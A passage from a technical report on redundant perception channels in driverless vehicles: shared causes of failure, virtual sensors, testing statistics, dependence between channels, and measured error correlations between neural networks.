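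| Power | A voltage drop restarts the computers of both channels | Interrupt each supply in turn; use separate supplies |
| Clock | Wrong timestamps put the pedestrian in the wrong place in both outputs | Shift the clock during a test; check it against a second one |
| Calibration | One wrong reference angle moves her out of the vehicle's path in both outputs | Introduce known errors; use a separate reference for each channel |
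| Training data | The fleet never recorded anyone in a wheelchair | Stage the missing cases; record extra drives for each channel |
| Labels | One set of labels treats a person as background for both networks | Have a second team relabel a sample without seeing the first labels |
| Pretrained backbone | Both networks started from weights with the same weakness | Test both on the backbone's known errors; start from different weights |
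| Development team and tools | A bug in shared training code discards small objects | Plant known objects in the data and check that they survive; use separate code |
| Specification | Neither channel has to detect a person lying on the road | Compare the specification with accident records; test the cases it omits |
| Voter and tracker | A matching error drops detections from both channels | Replay recorded detections; keep the code simple enough to review fully |

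The row on mounting shows why the grouping of sensors into channels matters. Mud on the roof housing leaves the radar working, but the developers should count the mud as disabling both channels until they have tested the lidar-radar network on radar alone.

Sensors can also fail to cover each other's blind spots even when they are positioned to do so. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart whose lidar was meant to cover the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. This problem had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation, so a developer who relied on simulation alone would have recorded the blind spot as covered.

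If both channels use the same wrong clock or calibration reference, they can agree perfectly while both are wrong, so comparing their outputs will not reveal the error, as with the two frozen vanes. At 50 km/h, a timestamp error of a tenth of a second can misplace a stationary pedestrian by 1.4 metres, the distance the vehicle travels in that time. An angle error of 1 degree shifts the measured position of a pedestrian 50 metres ahead sideways by about 0.9 metres, perhaps from the edge of the lane to the pavement. Calibrating the camera against the lidar makes the two agree, but it also copies any error in the lidar's position to the camera.

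Shared labels can also hide the errors they cause. Annotators often draw one set of boxes around people and apply it to the recordings from both sensors. If they overlook someone, both networks learn to ignore similar people, and a test set labelled in the same way counts these missed detections as correct. A low measured error correlation may therefore only mean that the test labels omit the same people the networks miss, which is a good reason to do the analysis before measuring the correlation. The same can happen if one network labels the data automatically.

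A pretrained backbone is a network, or the first layers of one, already trained on a large general dataset. Developers start from one to save data and computing time. A camera network and a lidar network can share a backbone, because developers can turn a lidar scan into an image and process it with a network first trained on photographs. Starting the two networks from different weights is a fairly easy way to avoid this, though two backbones trained on the same photographs may still share weaknesses.

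Bloomfield and colleagues recommend diversity in sensor manufacturers, machine-learning platforms, network architectures and training data, with a testing team separate from the developers. But they warn against assuming that this makes failures independent, since separate teams tend to make similar mistakes on the parts of a problem that are hard for everyone. In experiments with conventional software, adding a second, diverse program typically made failures 10 to 100 times rarer. At that rate, two programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together about once in 100,000 to once in a million demands, compared with once in 100 million if their failures were independent.

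Retraining can remove a difference between channels that the safety case relied on. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classified computer traffic as clean or hostile, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test sessions, it now misclassified 784 that it had classified correctly before. They point out that a camera network might likewise lose its ability to cover for a particular lidar failure while its average score improves. They did not observe this in a vehicle, but developers could easily check for it after each retraining by rerunning the recordings in which only the camera found the pedestrian and counting how many it now misses.

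Ordinary engineering changes can remove some shared causes, for example by giving each channel its own power supply and training code. But both channels will always encounter the same weather and the same hidden pedestrians. For those causes, the developers have to measure how often both channels miss the same object, or restrict where and how fast the vehicle drives. Adding more of the same sensor does little for either group of causes. In *Request for references on measures to manage failures for homogeneous sensor redundancy* (2019), Watts, an engineer at Bosch, asked colleagues on a mailing list how to build a safe system from three to eight identical sensors. He wrote that demonstrating freedom from dependent failures in such an array "seems problematic".

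### Virtual sensors

Some redundancy requires no additional device. A virtual sensor uses data the vehicle already has to estimate what a physical sensor would measure. Bosch's *Virtual Redundancy*, a white paper from July 2026, proposes such estimates as an alternative to backup sensors and their wiring. Its AI models would use data such as wheel speeds, camera perception and vehicle dynamics. If one wheel-speed sensor broke, for example, software might estimate that wheel's speed from the speeds of the other wheels and the motion of the vehicle.

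Bosch pairs the AI model with an independent monitor, which checks that the inputs lie within the conditions for which engineers validated the model and that its output is not too uncertain. If either check fails, the vehicle switches to a physics-based estimate or a reduced mode of operation, then moves towards a safe state. This is a sensible design for replacing a lost signal. Bosch also claims up to 30% less overhead for safety hardware and up to 40% shorter integration times, but its white paper gives no data for either figure.

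What the virtual sensor cannot do is observe the world a second time. Let $X$ be the true state of the scene, $Y$ the signals the vehicle already has, and $V=f(Y)$ the virtual sensor's output. Then

$$I(X;V\mid Y)=0.$$

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the amount that $V$ reveals about $X$ once $Y$ is known. Training can teach the function $f$ how tall people usually are or how wheel speeds relate to each other, but it adds no observation of this street at this moment. If low sun hides a pedestrian completely from the camera, she will also be missing from a depth map calculated from its image. $V$ can still be useful despite the zero, since it may be easier for a later network to process than the raw signals, which would help the vehicle make better use of the evidence it already has.

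Whether a virtual sensor helps therefore depends on its role. If it replaces a broken device, it only needs to be accurate enough when calculated from the remaining signals. Engineers can test this by disconnecting the device and comparing the estimate with a reference measurement. But a virtual sensor can do harm when it is used as an extra voter. Suppose a vehicle takes a 2-out-of-3 vote among its camera, its lidar and a virtual lidar calculated from the camera image. Two of the three votes then depend on the camera, so when the camera misses a pedestrian, those two votes can outvote the lidar even if it detected the pedestrian.

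A virtual sensor can also check the device it imitates if it uses other signals. In such a check on Flight 888T, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. With two vanes frozen, the results no longer matched, and according to the findings Albright reproduces, a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight. The crew did not notice it. In a driverless vehicle, the software would have to respond to such a mismatch, for instance by slowing the vehicle until the two estimates agree again.

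## Calculating how much testing redundancy can save

Suppose developers test a vehicle without redundancy and tolerate at most one missed pedestrian in 1,000 encounters. The vehicle passes only if it misses nobody. A test of 1,000 encounters is too short, because a vehicle that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on average would still pass 37% of the time.

Let $p$ be the tolerated probability of failure in one trial. If trials are independent, a vehicle right at the limit gets through $N$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. The developers choose a significance level $\alpha$, the largest chance they accept of passing a vehicle that fails too often, and require

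$$(1-p)^N\le\alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}\approx-\frac{\ln\alpha}{p}.$$

At $\alpha$ = 5%, $-\ln\alpha$ is about 3, so this test needs about 3,000 encounters. At $\alpha$ = 0.01% it needs about 9,200. To allow for one failure, a developer has to plan a longer test from the start, with about $4.7/p$ trials at the 5% level.

### The cost of direct evidence

Gottschalk and colleagues applied this formula to deaths on German roads. The table follows their most lenient assumptions.

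| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| German traffic in 2019 | 1 death per 250 million km |
| Automated driving must be 10 times safer | 1 per 2.5 billion km |
| Perception may cause half of the remaining deaths | 1 per 5 billion km |
| Failure-free distance at $\alpha$ = 5% | 15 billion km |
| One labelled frame for every 10 metres | 1.5 trillion frames |

At five minutes a frame and the German minimum wage, labelling the frames would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of the country's economic output that year. The strictest assumptions require 23,000 trillion frames. Gottschalk and colleagues describe several of the factors as ad hoc, including the tenfold safety margin. They also count every frame, even on an empty road, because accidents have happened in situations that people considered harmless. Measuring injuries instead of deaths would require about a hundredth of the data.

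The calculation treats every perception failure as a fatal accident. Most pedestrians the system fails to detect survive, if only because they get out of the way, so a real safety case would first convert the permitted rate of deaths into a permitted rate of missed detections, as ISCaP does for crashes. That would shorten the 15-billion-kilometre test, but probably not enough to make it practical.

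### Two channels that fail independently

Now suppose the vehicle brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, and the two channels miss people independently. The vehicle fails only if both do, so each channel may fail with probability $\sqrt{p}$, which is far larger than $p$. With $n$ channels, of which one correct detection is enough, the number of trials for each channel is

$$N_i=-\frac{\ln(\alpha/n)}{p^{1/n}}.$$

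The formula divides $\alpha$ by $n$ because each of the $n$ tests could wrongly pass a bad channel, and the chances of that add up.

In the German example, $p$ is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre, so each of two channels may fail at most once in about 70,700 km. Showing this takes 261,000 failure-free kilometres per channel. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that the two channels together need 52.2 million labelled frames, almost 29,000 times fewer than the direct test. At the same price per frame, labelling would cost about 40 million euros, which a car maker could afford. With three channels, the formula gives about 2.1 million frames. Gottschalk and colleagues report 1.54 million, apparently because they did not divide $\alpha$ in that case.

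Redundancy reduces the testing needed only for missed detections. False detections from both channels add up, so each channel would have to stay within about half of the vehicle's limit, and the developers would have to run the full length of testing to show that it does. This may still be practical, since a safety case can usually allow unnecessary braking far more often than pedestrian deaths.

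### Mobileye's case for separate channels

*The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a post by Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, explains why the company wants such a low failure rate. Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million accidents with injuries. At an assumed average of 10 mph, that is one accident in roughly 50,000 hours of driving. Shashua imagines a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day. The fleet would have an accident every day if it were 10 times safer than human drivers, and one every quarter if it were 1,000 times safer. He thinks robotaxis must be at least 1,000 times safer, which means no more than one accident in 50 million hours.

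If one hour counts as one trial, the formulas give 150 million failure-free hours for a direct test of this target at the 5% level, and about 26,000 hours for each of two independent channels. These results match Mobileye's product page, which claims hundreds of millions of hours for a fused system and tens of thousands for separate channels.

The strongest part of the argument is that failures can be counted separately for channels that can each drive the car alone. With a fused system, any update restarts the whole test. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) points out that the company can validate an update to one subsystem offline, on a much smaller set of data. On its safety page, Mobileye describes checking components such as pedestrian detection against recordings of billions of miles from customers' cars.

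The weakest part of the argument is multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities. Shashua compares the channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, and says the probability of both crashing at once is in all likelihood the product of their separate probabilities. That is reasonable for software bugs, but not for shared causes such as water, which can make both phones fail together.

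Weast makes the same calculation with rounder numbers. He gives each of two channels a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours and multiplies the two figures to get 100 million hours. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is only 2,000 times his own figure of 50,000 hours for a human.

Mobileye also extends the idea to tasks that a yes-or-no vote can't settle, such as locating a lane. In its investor slides, a "primary" system predicts where the lane is, a "guardian" checks whether that prediction is valid, and a "fallback" supplies another prediction if the guardian rejects the first. The output can be wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, the probability of a wrong output is at most about $3\epsilon^2$, but again only if the failures are independent.

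How much testing redundancy saves depends on the safety target. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires that the system fail no more often than human drivers and also eliminate unreasonable risk. The first condition is much less strict than requiring a failure rate 1,000 times lower than that of human drivers. If human drivers fail once in 50,000 hours, a direct test takes 150,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 vehicles could drive in a month at five hours a day. A company with such a fleet could test the first condition without the redundancy argument. Failure-free hours cannot demonstrate the second condition, because it is not a failure rate.

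### Allowing for some dependence

The theory behind the Mobileye design is more careful than the phone comparison. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* requires only that channels fail together at most $c$ times as often as independent channels would. It calls two yes-or-no random variables $r_1$ and $r_2$ "one side $c$-approximate independent" if

$$P(r_1\wedge r_2)\le c\,P(r_1)\,P(r_2).$$

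Here $r_i$ is 1 when channel $i$ fails. Fully independent channels have $c=1$. The condition is one-sided because it does no harm if channels fail together less often than independent channels would.

*On a Formal Model* then takes a majority vote of three subsystems, each with a probability of at most $p$ for a miss and at most $p$ for a ghost. The vote misses a hazard only if some pair of subsystems misses it. There are three pairs, each failing with probability at most $cp^2$, so the vote misses with probability at most $3cp^2$. The same holds for ghosts, which gives the corollary

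$$P(\text{miss or ghost})\le 6cp^2.$$

For a target of one dangerous error in a billion hours, the paper concludes that about 10⁵ examples per subsystem are enough, instead of 10⁹. With $c=1$, the formula allows each subsystem a rate of about one in 77,000, so the paper's figure of 10⁵ is the right order of magnitude.

Gottschalk and colleagues describe dependence by the error correlation $\rho$ instead. If two channels have the same failure probability $p$, they fail together with probability

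$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

Dividing by $p^2$ gives the conversion between the two measures:

$$c=1+\rho\,\frac{1-p}{p}\approx1+\frac{\rho}{p}.$$

Even a small correlation can therefore make $c$ very large. With $p$ = 0.00001 and $\rho$ = 0.01, joint failures are about 1,000 times as common as the product of the two failure rates. In the German example, this correlation raises the amount of labelled data needed from 52.2 million frames to 36.9 billion, so the saving over the direct test falls from a factor of about 29,000 to about 41. For the majority of three, the same correlation between each pair would raise the number of examples needed from 10⁵ to about 60 million.

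The next table shows the conversion for Shashua's target of one failure in 50 million hours, with $\alpha$ = 5% and two channels that fail equally often.

| Error correlation ρ | Permitted failures of each channel | c | Failure-free hours for each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 7,100 hours | 1 | 26,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 2 | 37,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 500,000 hours | 5,000 | 1.8 million |
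| 0.1 | 1 in 5 million hours | 500,000 | 18 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 25 million hours | 12.5 million | 92 million |

Testing therefore takes only "tens of thousands of hours" if the correlation is around 0.0001. If the correlation is above about 0.4, testing two channels on separate data takes longer than testing the whole vehicle. Gottschalk and colleagues say that even a correlation of 0.01 is rare in nature, and the correlations they measured between image classifiers were at least ten times higher.

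### Why unrelated channels still fail together

Two channels can have correlated errors even if neither has any influence on the other. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 is hard, say because the person wears dark clothes and is half hidden by a hedge. Each channel misses 1 in 100 of these pedestrians, independently of the other, and never misses anyone else. Its overall failure probability is then 1 in 100,000. The channels miss the same pedestrian in

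$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10\text{ million}}$$

of all encounters, whereas the product of the overall rates is 1 in 10 billion. This gives $\rho\approx0.01$ and $c=1{,}000$, the same values as before.

Reliability engineers have known this effect for decades from conventional software. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two complex channels A and B:

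$$P(\text{both fail})=P(A\text{ fails})\,P(B\text{ fails})+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Here $\theta_A$ is the probability that a program developed like A fails on a particular demand, an occasion on which the system has to act. It is high for hard demands and low for easy ones. If the same demands are hard for both channels, the covariance is positive, and the product of the channels' failure rates underestimates the probability that both fail. Even someone who knows each channel's failure rate exactly must still estimate the covariance.

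The example also illustrates the dispute between Mobileye and its critics. The saving in *On a Formal Model* depends on $c$ staying moderate as the channels improve, but if $\rho$ is fixed, $c$ grows. Suppose the developers cut each network's failure rate tenfold. If they do this by missing only 1 in 1,000 of the hard pedestrians, joint failures become 100 times rarer, $c$ stays at 1,000 and $\rho$ falls to 0.001. If they instead make nine-tenths of the hard encounters easy and leave the rest as hard as before, joint failures become only ten times rarer, $\rho$ stays at 0.01 and $c$ rises to 10,000. The second kind of progress seems more likely for learned systems, because developers collect training data for the problems they know about, and the remaining failures are concentrated in cases nobody thought of.

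### What counts as one trial

All these figures depend on the unit used to count failures. Gottschalk and colleagues' figure of 52.2 million frames is based on counting failures per kilometre, even though the data are counted in 10-metre frames. If each frame is a trial, the tolerated probability is 2 × 10⁻¹² per frame, and the same formula gives about 5.2 million frames for both channels.

In general, if $r$ is the tolerated rate of joint failures per kilometre and one trial is $u$ kilometres long, the test distance for each of two independent channels is

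$$D=-\ln(\alpha/2)\sqrt{\frac{u}{r}}.$$

A trial 100 times shorter therefore makes the test 10 times shorter.

| One trial | Distance for each channel | Labelled frames for both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 26,000 km | 5.2 million |
| 1 kilometre | 261,000 km | 52.2 million |
| 50 kilometres, about an hour | 1.8 million km | 369 million |

The direct test takes 15 billion kilometres whatever the unit, so the apparent benefit of redundancy changes by a factor of 70 between the first row and the last, although the vehicle is the same.

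Weast's calculation has the same problem. Multiplying 10,000 hours by 10,000 hours gives 100 million square hours, and treating the result as hours assumes that each trial lasts one hour. If he had counted in minutes, each channel would have had 600,000 minutes between failures, and the product would have been 360 billion minutes, or 6 billion hours, which is 60 times his figure for the same vehicle.

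To find the right unit, consider how long failures last. If failures of the two channels begin at rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, last for times $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, and are independent, then they begin to overlap at a rate of about

$$\lambda_A\lambda_B(\tau_A+\tau_B).$$

Squaring the rate for a single trial gives the same answer only when the trial is as long as the two failures combined. In Weast's example, if each failure lasts one second, the channels fail together about once in 180 billion hours, so his figure of 100 million hours is far too pessimistic. But if each lasts three hours, perhaps because of dirt on a lens, they fail together about once in 17 million hours, and his figure is six times too optimistic.

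A pedestrian is harmed only if both channels miss her at the same time, for long enough that the vehicle can no longer stop. In Salay and colleagues' analysis, a crash at 40 km/h required 14 missed frames, which took 1.4 seconds, or about 16 metres of driving. A 10-metre stretch is too short to contain such a failure. A kilometre is too long if all failures are this brief, because a camera miss at the start and a lidar miss at the end would count as a joint failure. This overestimates joint failures, so the error is on the safe side.

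The second and more important disadvantage of a short unit is that successive trials are probably not independent, which the formula for $N$ requires them to be. Gottschalk and colleagues chose 10 metres because they expected little correlation to remain over that distance, but a network that fails to recognise an unusual pedestrian will probably miss her throughout the approach. The most sensible unit is therefore the same as for the requirement on each channel, an encounter with one pedestrian, lasting from the moment she becomes relevant until the vehicle has passed or stopped. A channel fails in an encounter if a vehicle relying on that channel alone would have hit the pedestrian.

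Some causes of failure, such as fog or a dirty lens, can affect the detection of every pedestrian for an hour. Developers should test in those conditions separately, because if they average the results into a clear-weather total, thousands of easy encounters on sunny days will hide the failures in a few bad hours.

The 36.9 billion frames don't depend on the unit if the correlation is the same in each, but the correlation usually differs between units. If the camera misses a pedestrian early in the approach and the lidar misses her late, their errors coincide when counted per encounter but not per frame. A correlation is therefore of little use in these formulas unless it is reported with its unit.

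### Proving that the correlation is low

To reach the 52.2 million frames, the developers must know that the channels are nearly independent. How much data does it take to show that? Gottschalk and colleagues suppose that the true correlation is exactly zero. For two channels to bring the full saving, $\rho$ may be no larger than about the failure rate of one channel, $\sqrt{p}$. The uncertainty in a measured correlation near zero shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the developers need

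$$\frac{z}{\sqrt N}\le\sqrt p\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N\ge\frac{z^2}{p},$$

where $z$ depends on the required confidence. At the 5% level they use $z^2$ = 2.7. In the German example that makes 13.5 billion kilometres, compared with 15 billion for testing the vehicle directly.

Their derivation uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable for events this rare, but a simpler argument reaches the same conclusion. The probability that both channels fail equals the probability that the camera fails, times the probability that the lidar-radar channel fails when the camera has failed. To show at the 5% level that this second probability is at most 0.01, the developers need about 300 camera failures in which the lidar-radar channel was right every time. A camera good enough for the German target fails once in 50 million kilometres, so 300 failures take 15 billion kilometres. A direct test looks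 for joint failures, and the correlation also depends on joint failures, so random driving cannot measure one in fewer kilometres than the other.

This objection defeats any argument that relies only on failure counts from ordinary driving. The second channel is still useful on the road, because even correlated channels catch some of each other's misses. A team can also look for camera failures in conditions where they are more common. By testing on unlit roads in heavy rain, it may collect 300 of them in weeks, but it then needs a good estimate of how often customers drive in such conditions, and it will not find the failures that occur elsewhere.

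### Bounding the dependence by argument

Mobileye responds by arguing from the physics of the sensors that $c$ is small. According to *On a Formal Model*, radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras work less well in bad weather but are unlikely to be affected by metal. The paper describes the errors of such pairs as completely uncorrelated.

The argument does not require $c=1$, because a known constant $c$ makes the test for each channel only $\sqrt c$ times longer. With $c=100$, the test grows from 26,000 hours to 260,000, which a fleet of 1,000 vehicles could still complete in a couple of months. A developer with a convincing reason to believe that $c$ is below 100 would have a good case.

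However, physics probably cannot provide that reason. In the example with hard encounters, $c$ is 1 divided by the share of encounters that are hard, so a bound of 100 would mean that the channels' failures are spread over at least 1% of all encounters. A few very rare situations that make both networks fail, such as a person lying on the road, can push $c$ into the thousands, and these situations do not involve metal or weather. The physical argument therefore needs support from the analysis of shared causes, but even a thorough analysis only lists causes and does not give a value for $c$.

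Another reply is to include the remaining doubt in the result as a probability. Littlewood and Rushby do this with a Bayesian calculation, in which probabilities express how strongly an assessor believes something after seeing the evidence. The assessor sets aside a probability $C$ for all causes common to both channels and assumes that the system will fail if such a cause exists. They developed the method for a special kind of second channel, but the separate allowance for common causes makes sense for any pair of channels.

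British practice gives a guide to the size of $C$. Assessors there commonly refuse to accept claims of a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures. If a driverless vehicle has to brake for a pedestrian once in 100 hours, a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per encounter means one failure in 10 million hours. That alone is five times the rate Shashua's target allows, however good the two networks are. He would have to argue for a smaller $C$. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻⁷ plausible for genuine common causes in a system whose channels share almost nothing, but a camera network and a lidar network trained by one company on one fleet's recordings share much more.

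### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

In one case, probabilities can legitimately be multiplied without measuring any correlation. Littlewood and Rushby studied this case because of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody expected that much software to be free of faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, and it is simple enough that its design might contain no faults.

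They call the simple channel "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that it will never fail in a safety-critical way, however long it operates. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and $p_B$ the probability that channel B is *not* perfect. The proof takes three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, because B handles every demand.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A fails.
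3. The system then fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. A failure of A on one demand reveals nothing about whether B contains a fault, because B's design is the same on every demand. Given $p_A$ and $p_B$, the two events are independent.

The probability that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most $p_A\times p_B$. Hard demands would invalidate this product if both channels were complex, but they don't here because $p_B$ describes B as a whole, not its performance on a particular demand.

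An assessor does not know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and doubts about one may affect the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, for example, the developers of B may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into $C$ and arrive at a bound of about $C+P_AP_B$, where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's own probabilities. Suppose A fails in 1 of 1,000 demands, the assessor sees a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, and $C$ is 10⁻⁵. The result is

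$$10^{-5}+10^{-3}\times10^{-2}=2\times10^{-5}.$$

Supporting the figure for A takes about 3,000 failure-free demands, whereas directly testing the whole system to support a figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 150,000. The evidence for B comes mainly from analysis, such as a formal proof that its program meets the specification.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a way to combine confidence levels without assuming that the assessor's beliefs about $p_A$ and $p_B$ are independent. If an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below 10⁻⁴, the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸ with at least 85% confidence. The rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Adding the doubts works for any two channels, and dividing $\alpha$ by $n$ in the testing formula uses the same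 idea. Multiplying the claims is valid here only because one of them is about perfection.

A large neural network cannot be channel B. Littlewood and Rushby note that a single failure in the final tests rules out a claim of perfection, and every current pedestrian detector misses people in tests. Such a detector's probability of imperfection is therefore 1, so the product becomes $p_A\times1$ and the second channel adds nothing to the claim. A network that passed every test would be little better, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like and prove that the network meets it. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also restrict the bound to channels simple enough to be possibly perfect. The result therefore does not justify multiplying the failure rates of a camera network and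 a lidar-radar network.

Developers could use it by adding a third, much simpler channel, perhaps a short program that brakes when several lidar points in a row lie in the vehicle's path within its stopping distance. Verified fallback layers with no learned parts follow this approach. But the claim of perfection has to cover the sensor as well as the program. If dark clothing reflects too little laser light, the channel is imperfect even if its code is proven correct. The claim might hold for solid obstacles at low speed in clear air, and the safety case could then use the product only under those conditions.

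A simple channel also brakes unnecessarily, which tempts designers to let the complex channel overrule it. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby recount that two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the active one could no longer send its commands. A separate, simpler device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The investigators recommended that the simple device always be able to trigger the warning.

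## Measuring how often redundant channels fail together

The amount of testing that redundancy saves depends on how often both channels miss the same pedestrian. Researchers have measured such joint failures since the 1980s, first in conventional programs and later in neural networks. They have usually found more than they would expect if the channels failed independently, but how many more depends greatly on what the channels have in common.

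### Why separately built versions fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the versions run in parallel and vote on the result. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) traces the idea to the 1970s. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs, and it failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits was wrong. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), recount that the students' versions failed on the same inputs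 significantly more often than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson's team traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry. The students had worked without contact but found the same parts of the problem hard.

Eckhardt and Lee described this effect mathematically. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a version from a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

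$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=E[\theta]^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

$E[\theta]$ is the average failure rate of one version, so the first term is the rate at which versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is larger when difficulty varies more across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, even versions built by teams that never communicate will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

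Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with $\theta$ = 0.1, and the rest are easy, with $\theta$ = 0.0001. One version then fails on about 0.11% of inputs, and two versions fail together on

$$0.01\times0.1^2+0.99\times0.0001^2\approx0.0001$$

of them, or 1 in 10,000. The product of the two failure rates is 1 in 828,000, so joint failures are about 83 times as common as independence predicts. The error correlation is only 0.09, which many engineers would call low.

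Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions from different development processes, each with its own $\theta$. The covariance of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ then replaces the variance, as in Littlewood and Rushby's formula for two-channel systems. A covariance can be zero or negative, so two channels can do as well as independent ones, or better, if different inputs are hard for each. The next table keeps the numbers from the example but gives each channel its own hard 1% of inputs.

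| Share of channel A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail | Compared with the product |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 83 times |
| 10% | 1 in 98,000 | 8 times |
| 1%, as chance would give | 1 in 828,000 | equal |
| 0% | 1 in 4.8 million | about a sixth |

Two networks that process the same camera image are probably near the top of the table, because a pedestrian who barely shows up in the image is hard for both to detect. A camera and a lidar should be further down, since low sun makes detection harder for the camera and dark clothing makes it harder for the lidar. But a child behind a parked van is hard for every sensor to detect, and if only a tenth of the hard inputs are hard for both channels, joint failures are eight times as common as the product of the two channels' failure rates.

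Baudry and Monperrus similarly distinguish random diversity, where teams differ only by chance, from enforced diversity, where they must use different algorithms or data structures. They also cite studies in which competing database and web servers had very few failures in common. Diversity generally helps programs less than this. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a second program makes failures 10 to 100 times rarer, based on Knight and Leveson's data and a programming competition with many thousands of entrants.

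### Correlations between small neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers to measure how much their errors overlap. The classifiers either recognised handwritten letters or sorted tiny photographs into ten classes. The two networks in each pair had the same training data, architecture and method of choosing starting weights, or differed in one or more of these.

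| Pair | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything shared | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Letters, everything separate | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% |
| Photographs, everything shared | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Photographs, everything separate | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Separating the training data accounted for almost all of the drop in correlation. Changing the architecture or the starting weights changed the correlation by at most 0.01, so using two channels that differ only in network design may bring very little benefit.

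The last column is calculated here from Gottschalk and colleagues' figures with the formula $p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$, assuming that both networks in a pair are equally accurate. Separating everything lowered the correlation but also made each network less accurate. As a result, the number of letters that both networks got wrong did not fall, and the number of photographs that both got wrong rose. It is unclear why accuracy fell, because all the networks are supposed to have trained on the same amount of data. A developer who chose the pair of photograph classifiers with the lower correlation would have chosen the pair with more joint errors.

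Adding more networks helped less than one might expect. Five letter classifiers, each about 91% accurate, would all be wrong on about 6 letters in a million if their errors were independent, but they were all wrong on about 4% of the letters.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight equal groups by the two networks' confidence. They measured confidence by the entropy of the output probabilities, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class. In the most confident group the correlation was 0.99 or higher, and in the least confident group it was between 0.23 and 0.45. Comparing two confident networks would therefore catch almost none of their errors. This result is tentative because the confident groups probably contain few errors. Some of those errors may also come from mislabeled images, on which two good networks would both confidently give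 the right answer and be counted as wrong.

Gottschalk and colleagues tried to make networks fail on different inputs by adding a penalty during training. Whenever one network chose a wrong class, the penalty discouraged the other from giving that class a high probability. A mild penalty lowered the correlation between two letter classifiers to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very heavy penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. With five networks and a heavy penalty, one network was only 39% accurate. A different penalty, applied directly to the correlation, made it negative but improved the networks' combined accuracy less than the first penalty had. A network can always make its errors less correlated with another's by getting easy cases wrong, so a low correlation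 achieved in training is of little use unless joint errors also fall.

Giving each network a different view kept the correlation fairly low without any penalty. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits by various multiples of 20 degrees and flattened each view into an image, so that each of five networks saw the same digit from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.25, and at least one network was right for 97% of the digits. Training the networks to disagree did not improve the results further.

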